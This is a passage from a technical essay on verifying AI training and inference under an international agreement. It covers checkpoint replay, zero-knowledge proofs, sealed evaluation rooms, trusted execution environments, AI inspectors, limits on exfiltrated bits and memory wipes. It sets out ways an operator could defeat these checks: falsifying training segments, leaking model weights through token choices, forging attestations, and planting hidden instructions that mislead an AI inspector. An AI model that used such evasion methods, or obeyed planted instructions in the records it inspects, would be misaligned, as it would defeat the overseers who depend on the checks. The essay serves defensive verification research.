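| 1,000 | 258 | 25.8% | 0.84 PB, about €15,000 of disks | 25.8% |
| 10,000 | 294 | 2.9% | 8.4 PB, about €150,000 | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 298 | 0.3% | 84 PB, about €1.5 million | 0.3% |

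The disks are affordable even with 100,000 segments, but the operator would have to write 840 GB every eight seconds.

An operator may need to falsify only one segment to hide a forbidden phase of training halfway through a run. They could leave that phase out of the records and present the weights before and after it as the two ends of an ordinary segment. All the other segments would replay correctly, so a verifier who replayed 258 out of 1,000 would have about a one-in-four chance of catching the false one.

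Proof-of-learning, a 2021 scheme that Shavit built on, offers a partial answer. The verifier replays the segments in which the weights changed most, which would probably include a long hidden phase. Because GPUs round differently, the scheme accepts a segment if the recomputed weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Researchers later found ways to forge records that pass its checks.

Proof-of-training-data, which Shavit helped to develop, avoids most of the replaying. A model tends to do slightly better for a while on text it has just trained on, so the verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer says came just before it. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that a model can show the effect for all the declared data and still have trained on undeclared data.

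### Newer tests

*OVIG* also uses replay, but compares gradients instead of weights. The verifier computes the gradients at the recorded and recomputed ends of a segment, then checks whether they differ by more than limits set from honest replays on ten types of GPU. In tests with language, image and diffusion models, this caught every shortcut the researchers tried, such as skipping a tenth of each batch or using less precise numbers. When they reused the limits under changed conditions, the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments.

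The researchers estimate that replaying 5% of a run in segments of 2,000 steps, with five checkers repeating the work, adds about 14% to the computing. That estimate is for a job that adjusts only 25 million weights of a 4-billion-weight model. The researchers also leave out attacks on the running averages in the checkpoint.

Liu and Sharma check the run during training. Their software takes a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random 1% of the updates. On language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected almost all changes to the training data that were large enough to influence a model's behaviour. For the largest model, training took at most 19% longer. The system needs far less storage than one that saves every checkpoint, but it assumes the developer can't alter a scrambled program running on the developer's own machine. This may be adequate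 for a research leaderboard, for which Liu and Sharma built the system, but a state that controlled the machine would have plenty of time to reverse-engineer the program.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If a replay fails, the verifier and the operator may dispute whether the operator falsified the segment or the verifier botched the replay. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how a referee can settle such a dispute without enough compute to train the model. The method was designed for customers who don't trust the companies that run their computing jobs. A customer gives the same job to two companies and calls in the referee if the results differ.

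In the operator's run of one million steps, it would work like this:

1. Both sides send the referee hashes of 100 checkpoints, one every 10,000 steps. The referee finds the first pair that differ.
2. Both sides rerun those 10,000 steps and send hashes for every 100 steps. They then rerun the first disputed 100 steps and send a hash for each one. The referee now knows the first step on which they disagree.
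3. A step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications. Both sides send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each, and the referee finds the first operation where they part.
4. If the two sides agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee performs that one operation.

Each side repeats about 1% of the training, or 44,000 GPU-hours. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power it takes to run the model. If at least one side is honest, the referee always accepts the honest result, but it may accept a wrong one if both are dishonest. Rival states that want to expose each other's mistakes would meet the need for one honest side fairly well.

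Honest parties must also get identical bits, or the referee will find a difference even though neither cheated. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that makes every type of GPU add numbers in the same order. It made training a 1-billion-weight Llama model 67% slower on an A100, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight one took more than twice as long. The library supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU at a time, whereas the operator used 20,000. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh instead have the trainer calculate with extra digits and record which way it rounded in close cases, so that the auditor can copy those choices. They got identical results on three types of GPU, with training 20–40% slower, but their largest model had 117 million weights and they left distributed training for future work.

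The parties need a way to investigate failed comparisons, because hardware faults can cause them too. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. That is far more than Meta's six interruptions would suggest, though Meta's count leaves out errors that didn't stop the run. At these rates, the operator's run would contain between 44 and 440 errors. Each would spoil only the segment where it occurred, because the next replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which includes the error. Between 4% and 35% of the 1,000 segments would therefore fail an exact comparison even if the operator had done nothing wrong. Narrowing each failure to one operation would let the parties see whether a chip had produced a stray wrong number or the operator had run different code. A dishonest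 operator could try to disguise changes as stray errors, and the paper lists telling the two apart as an open problem.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Anyone who replays a segment needs the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a short file, produced by the operator, that anyone can use to check that a computation followed stated rules without seeing its private inputs.

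Making such a proof takes far more computation than checking it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for the operator's run, the proof would occupy the entire example site for five years. Proving is slow partly because the proof has to account for every intermediate number. It is also slow because the proof systems work with whole numbers, so the prover has to convert the model's calculations into a form GPUs were not designed for.

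In a June 2026 proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a verifier needs proof of only a sample of the computation. The operator first commits to the data, the initial weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, the operator's GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. When the verifier challenges a step, the operator reruns it and proves that a random sample of the numbers in each large matrix is correct and matches the earlier hashes. If the sample includes 4,605 numbers per matrix, an error affecting at least 1% of a matrix's numbers would go undetected only once in 10^20 challenges. Errors affecting a smaller share could be harder to detect.

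After the operator has made its commitments, the verifier chooses the data for the first step. Every later step depends on the first, so the operator can't pass off an old run as this month's work.

Most of the figures in the proposal are estimates. The projected run would train a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights on a budget of $100 million.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from making training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2%, rising with the length of the text | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with 8 H100s |
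| Speed lost when GPUs in one server combine large results in a repeatable order | 64–89% of bandwidth with existing settings | Measured; the proposed replacement software is only a design |
| Total slowdown for the 405-billion-weight model | About 2–10% | Projected, without the loss in the previous row |
| Proof of one complete training step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Projected |
| A typical set of challenges for the whole run | About $326,000 | Projected |
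| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Projected |

The greatest technical risk is the backward pass. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' first target is a model with one million weights, 405,000 times smaller than the one in their cost estimate, and they say that failure at that size would force them to redesign the protocol. Someone also has to work out which bytes on a cable belong to which gradient, since NVIDIA's communication software can arrange them differently between configurations. The taps would miss traffic between GPUs in the same server, and the proposal does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models. I would treat the 36 months as a research target, and the low overhead as plausible only for the parts that somebody has measured.

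### From a transcript to a compute figure

Once the verifier has accepted a transcript, it no longer has to take the developer's word for the amount of training data. It can calculate the operator's 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP itself, using the number of weights in the checkpoints and the number of tokens in the recorded batches. It can also estimate the run's GPU-hours from the replays. If one of the 1,000 segments takes 4,375 GPU-hours on the same kind of chip, the whole run should have taken about 4.4 million GPU-hours. If the operator had declared 5.5 million, it would have to explain the other 1.1 million.

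A replay can't show whether the chips discarded results and recalculated them or kept them in memory, because the numbers come out the same. An operator could falsely claim recalculation to hide a second job and still pass the replay.

In the zero-knowledge proposal, the operator commits to a FLOP limit before training. The proof for each training step adds that step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below the limit. The operator might try to hide computation by training on twice as much data as he declared. Half the batches would come from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If he ran extra steps instead, the taps would count more exchanges between servers than the transcript contains.

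All of this concerns one run. The transcript could be accurate even if the operator had trained a second model on other GPUs. Shavit likewise notes that volunteering hashed transcripts would not prove that a company had trained nothing else.

A transcript can also leave out much of the work behind the model it describes. Developers usually train smaller models first to choose the settings and the mix of data. If a run goes wrong, they may return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with different data, and a transcript that omits the abandoned steps still replays correctly. Another model may have generated the training text, and the EU's count includes that computation but the transcript does not. Shavit's snapshots would expose some of this, because the operator would have to give inspectors a transcript for every snapshot they found, including those from small or failed runs.

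### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the operator can't commit to the training data in advance, because the data consists of attempts the model writes during the run. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his advance commitments to this case.

The verifier would have to alternate between replaying the model's attempts and replaying the weight updates. It would regenerate a sample of the attempts from the recorded prompts, seeds and weights, and check their scores before repeating the update. The operator would need to record which version of the weights produced each attempt, and to keep discarded attempts. Scores are easiest to check when they follow a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with scores of this kind. If another model gives the scores, the verifier also needs that model, and perhaps the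 transcript of its training.

The two halves of the work can also take place at different sites. The example site could write attempts all month while a second data centre updated the weights. Every record at the example site would replay correctly as inference, and no GPU there would run a backward pass. The operator would have to keep bringing in new weights, either as full 140 GB copies of the 70-billion-parameter model or as changes only. The north-south taps would hash those deliveries, and a verifier who challenged them could ask why the model kept changing.

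## Who can examine raw records without learning the secrets in them?

The operator won't show his raw records to a rival's engineers, because they contain model weights and customers' conversations. But if he replays the work himself and reports that everything matched, the verifier has only another declaration. Lawfare describes an arrangement both sides would want, in which the operator runs an agreed program on his private data and the verifier sees only the result but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data.

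Leaks from the machines that check the records matter more than leaks elsewhere at the site, because some of these machines belong to the verifier and handle weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks even a few bits leaked from them could do damage. A single bit could reveal to the verifier whether a certain ministry is among the operator's customers. Cankaya would tolerate a slow leak from the operator's ordinary servers, because it would be of little use to someone running a large hidden AI service.

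### Three computers in a sealed room

Cankaya would put the evaluation environment inside the operator's data centre, so that no record leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It could be as small as three racks of servers. The challenges described earlier would run there as follows:

1. The operator, the verifier and a third party each supply a small cluster of computers, with hardware and software from separate sources. An air gap surrounds them, so nothing connects them to the outside except a few monitored fibres.
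2. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to challenge. This fibre has a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end, and the operator watches it for any signal in the wrong direction.
3. The operator supplies the raw records. Optical splitters give every cluster an identical copy of whatever enters.
4. Each cluster checks the hashes, replays the work and tests whether it obeyed the rules, using its own memory and processors.
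5. More splitters carry the results between the clusters for comparison. If the results differ, nothing leaves.
6. If they agree, the verdict passes through re-timing equipment that removes any message hidden in the light signal, and both parties receive a copy.

Each party needs to trust only its own cluster to calculate correctly. The verifier's cluster handles all the secrets in the challenged records, but it can release only a result that the operator's cluster has also computed independently. The result should be short, because a long report could be worded to carry a hidden message. A list of the challenged hashes is safe to include, because the verifier already had them.

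The comparison doesn't help if all the clusters share a flaw. An operator who found a bug in a software library that all three use could write a record that makes every cluster report a match. Giving each cluster separate software makes this less likely, but somebody has to write and test three versions. Cankaya also leaves some practical questions open, such as how to power the clusters safely and which device should turn the instructions into light before the splitters copy them.

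It also isn't settled where the room should be. Putting one in every data centre means guarding many rooms against leaks, while sharing a few means moving the operator's secrets off site. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a draft treaty text, lists rerunning declared workloads at the inspectorate's own facility as one possible method. A state that regards its model weights as a strategic asset would probably find that harder to accept than checks in its own data centres.

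### Using a fast machine that nobody trusts

Replaying a large model's computations quickly requires GPUs, but a GPU server is too complex for either side to be sure it is secure. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an instructor and an executor. The instructor is a computer simple enough for engineers to check its logic thoroughly. The executor is an ordinary GPU server that does the heavy calculation.

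Suppose the operator claims that a prompt produced certain numbers in the model's last layer. The instructor gives the executor the weights, the prompt and the settings, but withholds the claimed numbers. The executor runs the model and returns its own numbers, which the instructor compares with the claimed ones. Even if somebody has rigged the executor to support the operator's claims, it has no answer to copy, so it can return the right numbers only by doing the calculation. It could still return wrong numbers and make an honest record fail, but its results would then differ from those of the other clusters.

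This works only if the inputs don't contain the answer. An operator with an accomplice in the verifier's supply chain could write the false numbers into a setting that the model ignores, where the rigged executor could read them. The instructor should therefore pass on only what the replay needs, in a fixed format. The weights are a harder case because they have plenty of room for hidden data. If the operator had to commit to them before the month began, he at least couldn't add answers afterwards.

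The trusted part can be small. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, an academic design in which a simple "sentry" rechecks a processor's work before any output leaves the machine. The prototype needed 3,543 lines of hardware description code, few enough for engineers to attempt a mathematical proof that the circuit does what it should.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms inspectors have faced a similar problem. They can test whether a container holds a real warhead by measuring the radiation it emits, but a detailed reading would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier takes the reading, analyses it and shows the inspectors only the conclusion.

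Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect completely, and it released only a "go" or "no-go" result. TRIS used custom hardware in an isolated environment to perform a single logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

The electronics were much harder to trust. The country that owns the warhead must worry that the device will store or transmit the reading, and the inspectors that a hidden switch will make it show "go" for a fake. Both sides need to know that the device contains nothing extra. According to Cankaya, researchers have worked on this for three decades and have failed with anything more complex than an extremely minimal custom chip. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

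An evaluation environment has to run both models with billions of weights and, later, test programs that nobody has written yet. A jointly trusted device for one operation on one spectrum was already difficult to build, so there is little hope of a jointly trusted AI server in time for a treaty in the next few years. Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own server. But the verifier's machine would then handle the operator's secrets, so the operator would presumably want to wipe or destroy it before it left the building.

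### A clean room that relies on the chip maker

Parties willing to trust a chip maker can use one computer instead of three. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, describes a "verifiable clean room" and its work with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. An AI company supplies its model weights and the software to run them, and an auditor supplies the test questions and the code that applies them. Everything runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which attests to the software it loaded. The auditor receives only the results of the computation that both sides approved.

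Others have built similar systems. *Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that ran typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1, and Baker and colleagues mention a pilot by the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), benchmark developers evaluated a frontier-class proprietary model while its weights and their questions stayed secret. The next step is to extend the method to clusters of many servers, which the largest models need. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a substantial gap remains between demonstrations of confidential computing and production systems.

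These projects test a model's capabilities, but the verifier at the example site wants to know what a model did last month. The same kind of room could be used for that, with an agreed program that replays the challenged records.

One side always has physical possession of the clean room's machine. The Agentic AI Foundation points to the TEE.fail attack, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems with a device costing less than $1,000. An operator with such a key could forge the clean room's report. If the machine were in the verifier's building instead, the operator's weights would be at risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A clean room is a more reasonable choice for a regulator and a domestic company, and it should be much cheaper than three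 guarded clusters.

### Proving the answer without showing the record

With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator would commit to the model's weights and prove that they give the recorded answer. The verifier would check the proof on its own computer, so it wouldn't need a machine near the records. Cankaya treats this as his plan B, to replace the sealed rooms if the technology matures.

Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) believe their system, *zkLLM*, was the first such system designed for large language models. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and the verifier can check the multiplications without repeating them. The verifier picks random numbers, and the operator has to show that a sum of the claimed results, weighted using those numbers, agrees with the inputs. A wrong result would almost certainly fail this check.

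Some other steps, such as exponentials, can't be written as a few additions and multiplications. For these, the operator shows that every value he used appears in a public table. If S stands for the secret values and T for the table, this is true exactly when there are counts m that satisfy the following equation for every X:

Sum of 1 ÷ (X + Sᵢ) = sum of mⱼ ÷ (X + Tⱼ)

If the secret values are 3, 3 and 5 and the table contains 1, 3 and 5, the counts are 0, 2 and 1. If one of the secret values were 4, no counts would make the two sides equal. The verifier never sees the values. It tests the equation at a single random X, where a false claim would almost certainly fail.

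For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights, proving one forward pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, or about 2.6 tokens per second. The proof was smaller than 200 kB, and checking it took one to three seconds. The forward pass alone would take the same GPU well under a second, so proving it took roughly 2,000 times as long.

The fastest results so far appear to come from a start-up called Attestable. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the company's figures from August 2026 for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 model on one H100. The system handled 53 tokens per second for a text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 per second for four texts of 4,000. The proofs were 4 to 8 MB, and an ordinary processor checked them in under 0.7 seconds. The token rate is about 20 times zkLLM's, for a model more than twice as large, although some of the gain comes from the newer chip.

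Attestable's system can't yet handle longer texts, and it converts the numbers in matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The company had not named its proof system when it published the figures, so outsiders couldn't work out how hard it would be to forge a proof. A rival state would want to know that before considering the speed. Other systems are at an earlier stage. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time, but noze notes that the measurements for complete layers stop at a width of 128. The 13-billion-weight Llama model has a width of 5,120.

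Because the verifier only samples the records, even zkLLM might be fast enough. In the earlier estimate, 3,000 challenges at the example site involve 450,000 conversations of 6,000 tokens each. Cankaya infers from zkLLM's results that proving time grows with about the square root of the model's size. If proving time also grows in proportion to the length of the text, proving all those conversations would take about 580,000 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of the site's GPU-hours for the month. A plain replay would take 190 GPU-hours. If each hash covered a single answer, the proofs would take less than 4,000 GPU-hours.

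Rounding is a bigger obstacle than the amount of computation the proofs require. zkLLM calculates with whole numbers, so it proves a close approximation of what the GPU did. The approximation hardly affects the model's quality, but the verifier would again have to accept small differences, which leave room for hidden messages. Cankaya's program for imitating a GPU's exact rounding could in principle run inside a proof, but nobody has worked out how to do this efficiently. zkLLM also requires the model's structure to be public, including its number of layers, and some companies keep that secret.

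### Deciding whether the work was allowed

For some rules, the compliance check is exact. If a treaty lists approved models, the evaluation environment can hash the weights and check whether the hash is on the list. The operator would need separate approval for every fine-tuned version, since each has its own hash. To check a rule that allows only inference, the environment can confirm that the replayed work contains no backward pass and no weight update.

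Neither check shows the verifier what an answer was for. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a record answers a question only if some procedure could work out the truth from the record's contents. The text of the 500 mathematics problems fails this test because no inspector, however intelligent, could tell from it whether the problems were meant for a class or a training set. The verifier would need a different record, such as one showing which account sent the prompt, or the training data of the operator's next model.

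Other forbidden uses do leave traces in the text. Cankaya's examples include fraud, covert influence campaigns and help with chemical or biological weapons. Somebody still has to judge whether a conversation about pathogens is coursework or weapons research. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that such open-ended questions are hard to turn into the precise statements that a zero-knowledge proof needs. Human inspectors would learn the secrets by reading the records, and there may be hundreds of thousands of conversations, so the job would probably fall to a language model.

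### AI inspectors and their errors

In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built an AI inspector that reads private files and answers questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner first commits to a hash of each file, so he can't change the files during the inspection. Every file the inspector opens is recorded in a chain of hashes that both sides sign. The design runs the inspector inside a TEE, but in the tests Rowstron emulated the TEE, and the inspector sent what it read to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A state would be unlikely to allow that with its own secrets.

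He tested it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. An inspection took between 20 and 85 minutes.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper, and did it produce the results? (correct paper) | "Yes" except for five answers, which seemed justified when a person read the explanations |
| The same two questions with a paper chosen at random from the others | "No" in all 42 cases |
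| Is the code complete, is it of production quality, and is its cryptography correct? | 18 of 63 answers changed when only the paper was swapped |

The inspector was reliable when the right answer was clear. The answers that changed are more worrying, because the code was the same both times. Rowstron found that most of these were borderline cases, but he did not check every answer by hand.

An AI inspector can also miss visible defects. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on files documenting computer-network tasks. Six files were accurate, and 24 were copies with one visible defect each, such as an outdated snapshot or output from an undeclared command. Both models read every file three times and accepted all 24 defective ones. A simple rule-based program, written for the four types of defect in the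 test, rejected all 24. Larger models might well do better, but there is no reason to use a language model to check anything that the parties can define exactly.

False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is forbidden, and the inspector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 450,000 conversations, it would flag about 400 forbidden ones and 4,500 innocent ones. The parties would need a second way to check the flagged conversations without handing them all to the verifier.

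Cankaya's sealed room releases a verdict only if its three clusters agree. If each cluster ran a different AI inspector, they would often disagree on borderline cases. The parties could run the same inspector with the same seed on every cluster and use the exact replay methods to get identical answers, but then a text that caused a wrong verdict on one cluster would cause it on all three.

An operator could try to fool the inspector by hiding instructions for it in the records. Rowstron accepts that he can't prevent this and relies on the signed chain of hashes to preserve the evidence in case anyone becomes suspicious later. That is a reasonable deterrent for a company's own code, because the company would struggle to explain a line telling the inspector to ignore errors. It is weaker for chatbot records, because customers write such instructions too, so finding one doesn't show that the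 operator planted it. If the inspector is a public model, the operator can also practise on a copy until it finds instructions that work.

The operator also needs protection from the verifier's questions. A verifier could ask whether the first digit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. Rowstron limits a session to about 40 questions. Each question has four possible answers, so an answer reveals at most two bits and a session at most about 80. A 256-bit key would take at least four sessions to extract, so the limit also has to cover repeated inspections.

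*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* limits the questions a verifier can ask. Both parties sign a plan that sets out what an open-source AI classifier may look for, and any change needs new signatures. *Auditor in a box* applies a similar set-up to repeated checks of an AI company by an outside auditor. The operator can then be sure that the verifier isn't searching the records for anything outside the plan, but also knows in advance what the verifier will look for.

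## How can a verifier rule out computation that left no record?

The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose for the north-south links can stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site, but they can't prevent the work. With taps and replay alone, the verifier can establish only an upper bound on how many unexplained bits left the site, so it can't rule out that other computation ran.

### Counting unexplained bits

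*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) proposes a verification scheme based on this weaker claim. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through a device that records commitments to it. The verifier periodically picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less other information the output can carry. The prover could do this recomputation in an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier could do it in one that the prover controls, or the prover could supply a zero-knowledge proof. A prototype is planned but has not yet been built.

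Information theory gives a way to measure the room that is left. If the permitted computation gives probability p to the token that the operator sent, then:

Unexplained bits in the token = log₂(1 ÷ p)

If 98 of every 100 tokens are certain (zero bits each) and the other two are coin tosses (one bit each), the average is 0.02 bits per token. That matches Rinberg and colleagues' lower estimate for approximate replay. Their higher estimate was about 0.1.

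Cankaya and colleagues apply the higher figure to a site with 200,000 GPUs:

- 200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second
- 1 TB is 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

At half that rate, copying the 70-billion-parameter model out of the example site would take less than 16 hours. The verifier could conclude only that no more than 6.5 TB of unexplained data had left the site during the 30 days, which is enough for 46 copies of the model. The lower estimate still allows nine copies. Both figures assume that the site runs at full output and that the operator controls the wording of every answer, so a real leak would probably be smaller, but the limit is still too loose to be of much use in ruling out the export of a model.

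Exact replay would change this. If the operator has to log everything that affects rounding, each token in an honest record has a probability of 1 and carries no unexplained bits. The operator could then leak data only through false records, and the limit on leaked data would depend on how many records the verifier opens. Finding a single 140 GB export among the month's records takes about 2.2 million challenges. By the earlier replay estimate, these would use about 140,000 GPU-hours, or 0.2% of the site's GPU-hours for the month. With approximate replay, extra challenges help much less, because the leaked bits are within the tolerance that every honest record needs.

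Small exports would still go undetected. One gigabyte fits into about 33,000 of the month's 3.5 trillion records. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 33,000 records, the verifier would need over 300 million challenges, which would take more than a quarter of the site's GPU time.

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest a remedy that doesn't need exact replay. A warden could add a little noise to the scores of the most likely tokens, just enough to mask rounding differences, and choose the token itself, so that the operator no longer decides near-ties. The GPUs would have to send the warden about 50 scores per token and wait for its choice, but this would take microseconds, while generating a token takes 30 milliseconds.

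### Other ways out

Cankaya and colleagues expect wording to be by far the largest leak remaining on the tapped links. The table shows their failure estimate scaled to the example site, along with an estimate for leaks that bypass the cables.

| Channel | Estimated size | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Packet timing and order | Potentially very large if nobody controls it, small afterwards | A fixed schedule and a fixed order of connections |
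| Interrupted answers blamed on faulty hardware | About 600 bits a day | Checking failure rates, or adding random interruptions |
| Physical signals that bypass the taps | A few thousand bits per second after countermeasures | Enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and inspections |
| Data hidden in incoming prompts | No limit yet | Possibly rewriting prompts without changing their meaning |

The estimate for physical signals comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It argues that trying to stop every bit from leaking would be needlessly expensive. At 5,000 bits per second, a 70-billion-parameter model stored in 8-bit numbers would take more than three years to leak out. The survey estimates that parts for the defences would cost less than 1% as much as the monitored cluster.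 That is one researcher's expectation after a three-week project, and nobody has yet tested the combined defences against a serious attacker.

A few thousand bits per second may be too slow to send out a model, but some useful results are much shorter. If the operator secretly tried 1,000 ways of training a model, he would need only ten bits to report which worked best. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that hidden work whose results are very short is the main remaining risk, and that a verifier needs other checks on what the machines are doing.

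### Leaving no room in memory

A hidden job needs memory for its weights. In a memory challenge, the verifier has the operator fill the unused memory with random data, then asks for parts of that data at unpredictable moments. If the right data come back quickly enough, they must have been in memory, so no other job was using that space. Cankaya treats these challenges as an optional second source of evidence alongside the taps.

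Suppose the declared work and the random data together account for 95% of the memory on each 80 GB GPU, leaving 4 GB. A copy of the 70-billion-parameter model in training needs 1.1 TB. It would fit on 14 empty GPUs, but the operator would have to spread it over about 280, and these would have to exchange much more data.

It is easier to show that a GPU is idle than to show that it is running a permitted model and little else. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a research note from December 2025, looks for a way to do both. For the harder case, its method would scramble the whole computation so that the operator couldn't meanwhile use the memory for anything else, but the known ways of scrambling a program like this are far too slow for practical use. The operator might also evade the check by keeping the random data on a disk or having the server's main processor answer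 the challenges. The note leaves open whether a time limit would expose this on an H100.

According to the note, such a protocol may also be unnecessary. If two governments only want to run one agreed model, they could put the GPUs in Greenland and have an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together. That would be simpler but wouldn't suit a commercial operator who changes software every few days.

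### Wiping the memory

A memory challenge limits the space a hidden job can use while it runs. A wipe destroys anything the job has already stored, such as a half-trained model, and the operator then reloads only the declared software and weights.

Amodo Design, which is building the H200 pilot, describes its first tests in *Memory Wipes*. The verifier sends a seed to the prover's machine, which uses it to calculate a long series of hashes and writes them over everything in its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and checks them against answers it has already calculated from the seed, so it doesn't need a copy of the whole series.

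The time limit prevents the machine from discarding a value and recalculating it when asked. Amodo allowed one millisecond, in which the server's processor could compute 40,900 hashes. Recreating any value the verifier might request takes at least 65,536 hashes, so a machine that had discarded the value would answer too late.

This protection makes the wipe slow because the machine has to calculate many hashes that it doesn't keep. In one set-up, filling 130 GiB would have taken 61 hours, because it meant calculating about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold. Amodo made the wipe much faster by dividing the memory into smaller blocks. Scaling up from its H200 tests, it estimates that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks. This estimate corrects Amodo's first analysis, which missed part of the security requirement.

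Disks are much slower. Amodo's 1 TB test drive was supposed to write 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed down after the first 12 GiB and averaged 160 MiB per second. At that speed, writing to all 15 TB of disk in a GB200 system would take more than 24 hours. Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once and asks whether data centres could keep their disks away from the GPU trays.

If a 43-minute wipe worked at the example site, doing it once a day would take 3% of the GPU time. At $2 per million tokens, the operator would lose about $1 million in sales a day. All the machines would have to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise the operator could move the data from one to another and back.

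Some memory also can't be wiped because it holds the drivers and the wiping program. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than 1 GiB per system. If each of the example site's 12,500 eight-GPU servers kept 1 GiB, the site would still have 13 TB of unwiped memory. That could hold the weights of 96 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model, though split across servers in pieces of at most 1 GiB. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

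### Sampling the inside and guarding the outside

Taps on the east-west links could directly record gradients from a hidden training run if they crossed a tapped link. Each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model produces about 140 GB of gradients per step, so a random 0.01% sample would capture 14 MB per step on average. The operator would then have to name a declared workload that reproduces the sampled gradients, which is impossible if they came from a hidden run.

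Gradients mean little without a manifest that explains them, which is one reason Cankaya would still start with the north-south links. In his earlier note on network taps, he leaves open whether the light needs amplifying after a splitter and how to sample a signal that the hardware spreads over several fibres.

All these checks assume that the operator can't simply carry the results out. A single 28 TB disk could hold 200 copies of the model. Cankaya's design therefore relies on guards and cameras as much as on electronics. The verifier would continuously monitor:

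- who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch
- the cabling of the taps and sensors
- unusual radio or sound signals from the servers
- the outside perimeter

The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm, so that they couldn't leak the operator's secrets. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the equipment, and MIRI describes several levels of inspection. Opening a server could reveal an undeclared disk, which might otherwise preserve a hidden model through every wipe. X-rays could reveal differences from the official design, and inspectors could take a few parts to a laboratory and destroy them in the search. According to the survey, even this might not find everything an advanced state could hide. But the operator couldn't be sure of escaping detection, which may be enough to deter cheating if being caught once would end the agreement.

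### Three thresholds for slowing training

A verifier also has to decide how small the remaining gap must be. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assumes a developer has secretly moved 5% of its computing power to undeclared sites. The monitored 95% would generate the attempts and the hidden 5% would update the model, as in the earlier case of reinforcement learning split between two sites.

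Clymer thinks current prototypes would hardly slow this down. They leave about 1% of the output unexplained, and the developer could use that 1% to send out the best attempts. The hidden sites could process only a small share of the attempts anyway, and several papers suggest that training on only the most informative ones works about as well as training on all of them. Clymer proposes three measures and says any one of them would probably make training with today's algorithms impractical.

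| Measure | Clymer's threshold | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for computation or memory | More than 95% explained | Hidden work of up to 5.9% of capacity, under the strictest power checks |
| Wiping memory | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes per wipe, without disks |
| Recomputing outputs | Covert capacity below 0.01% | Below 0.5% with approximate replay |

The 95% threshold follows from the size of the hidden sites. If the developer can hide only another 5% of work on his monitored machines, he adds little to what he already has at the hidden sites. The power result in the table, from *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, comes close to this threshold, but it depends on a clock-speed reading that the verifier can't yet trust.

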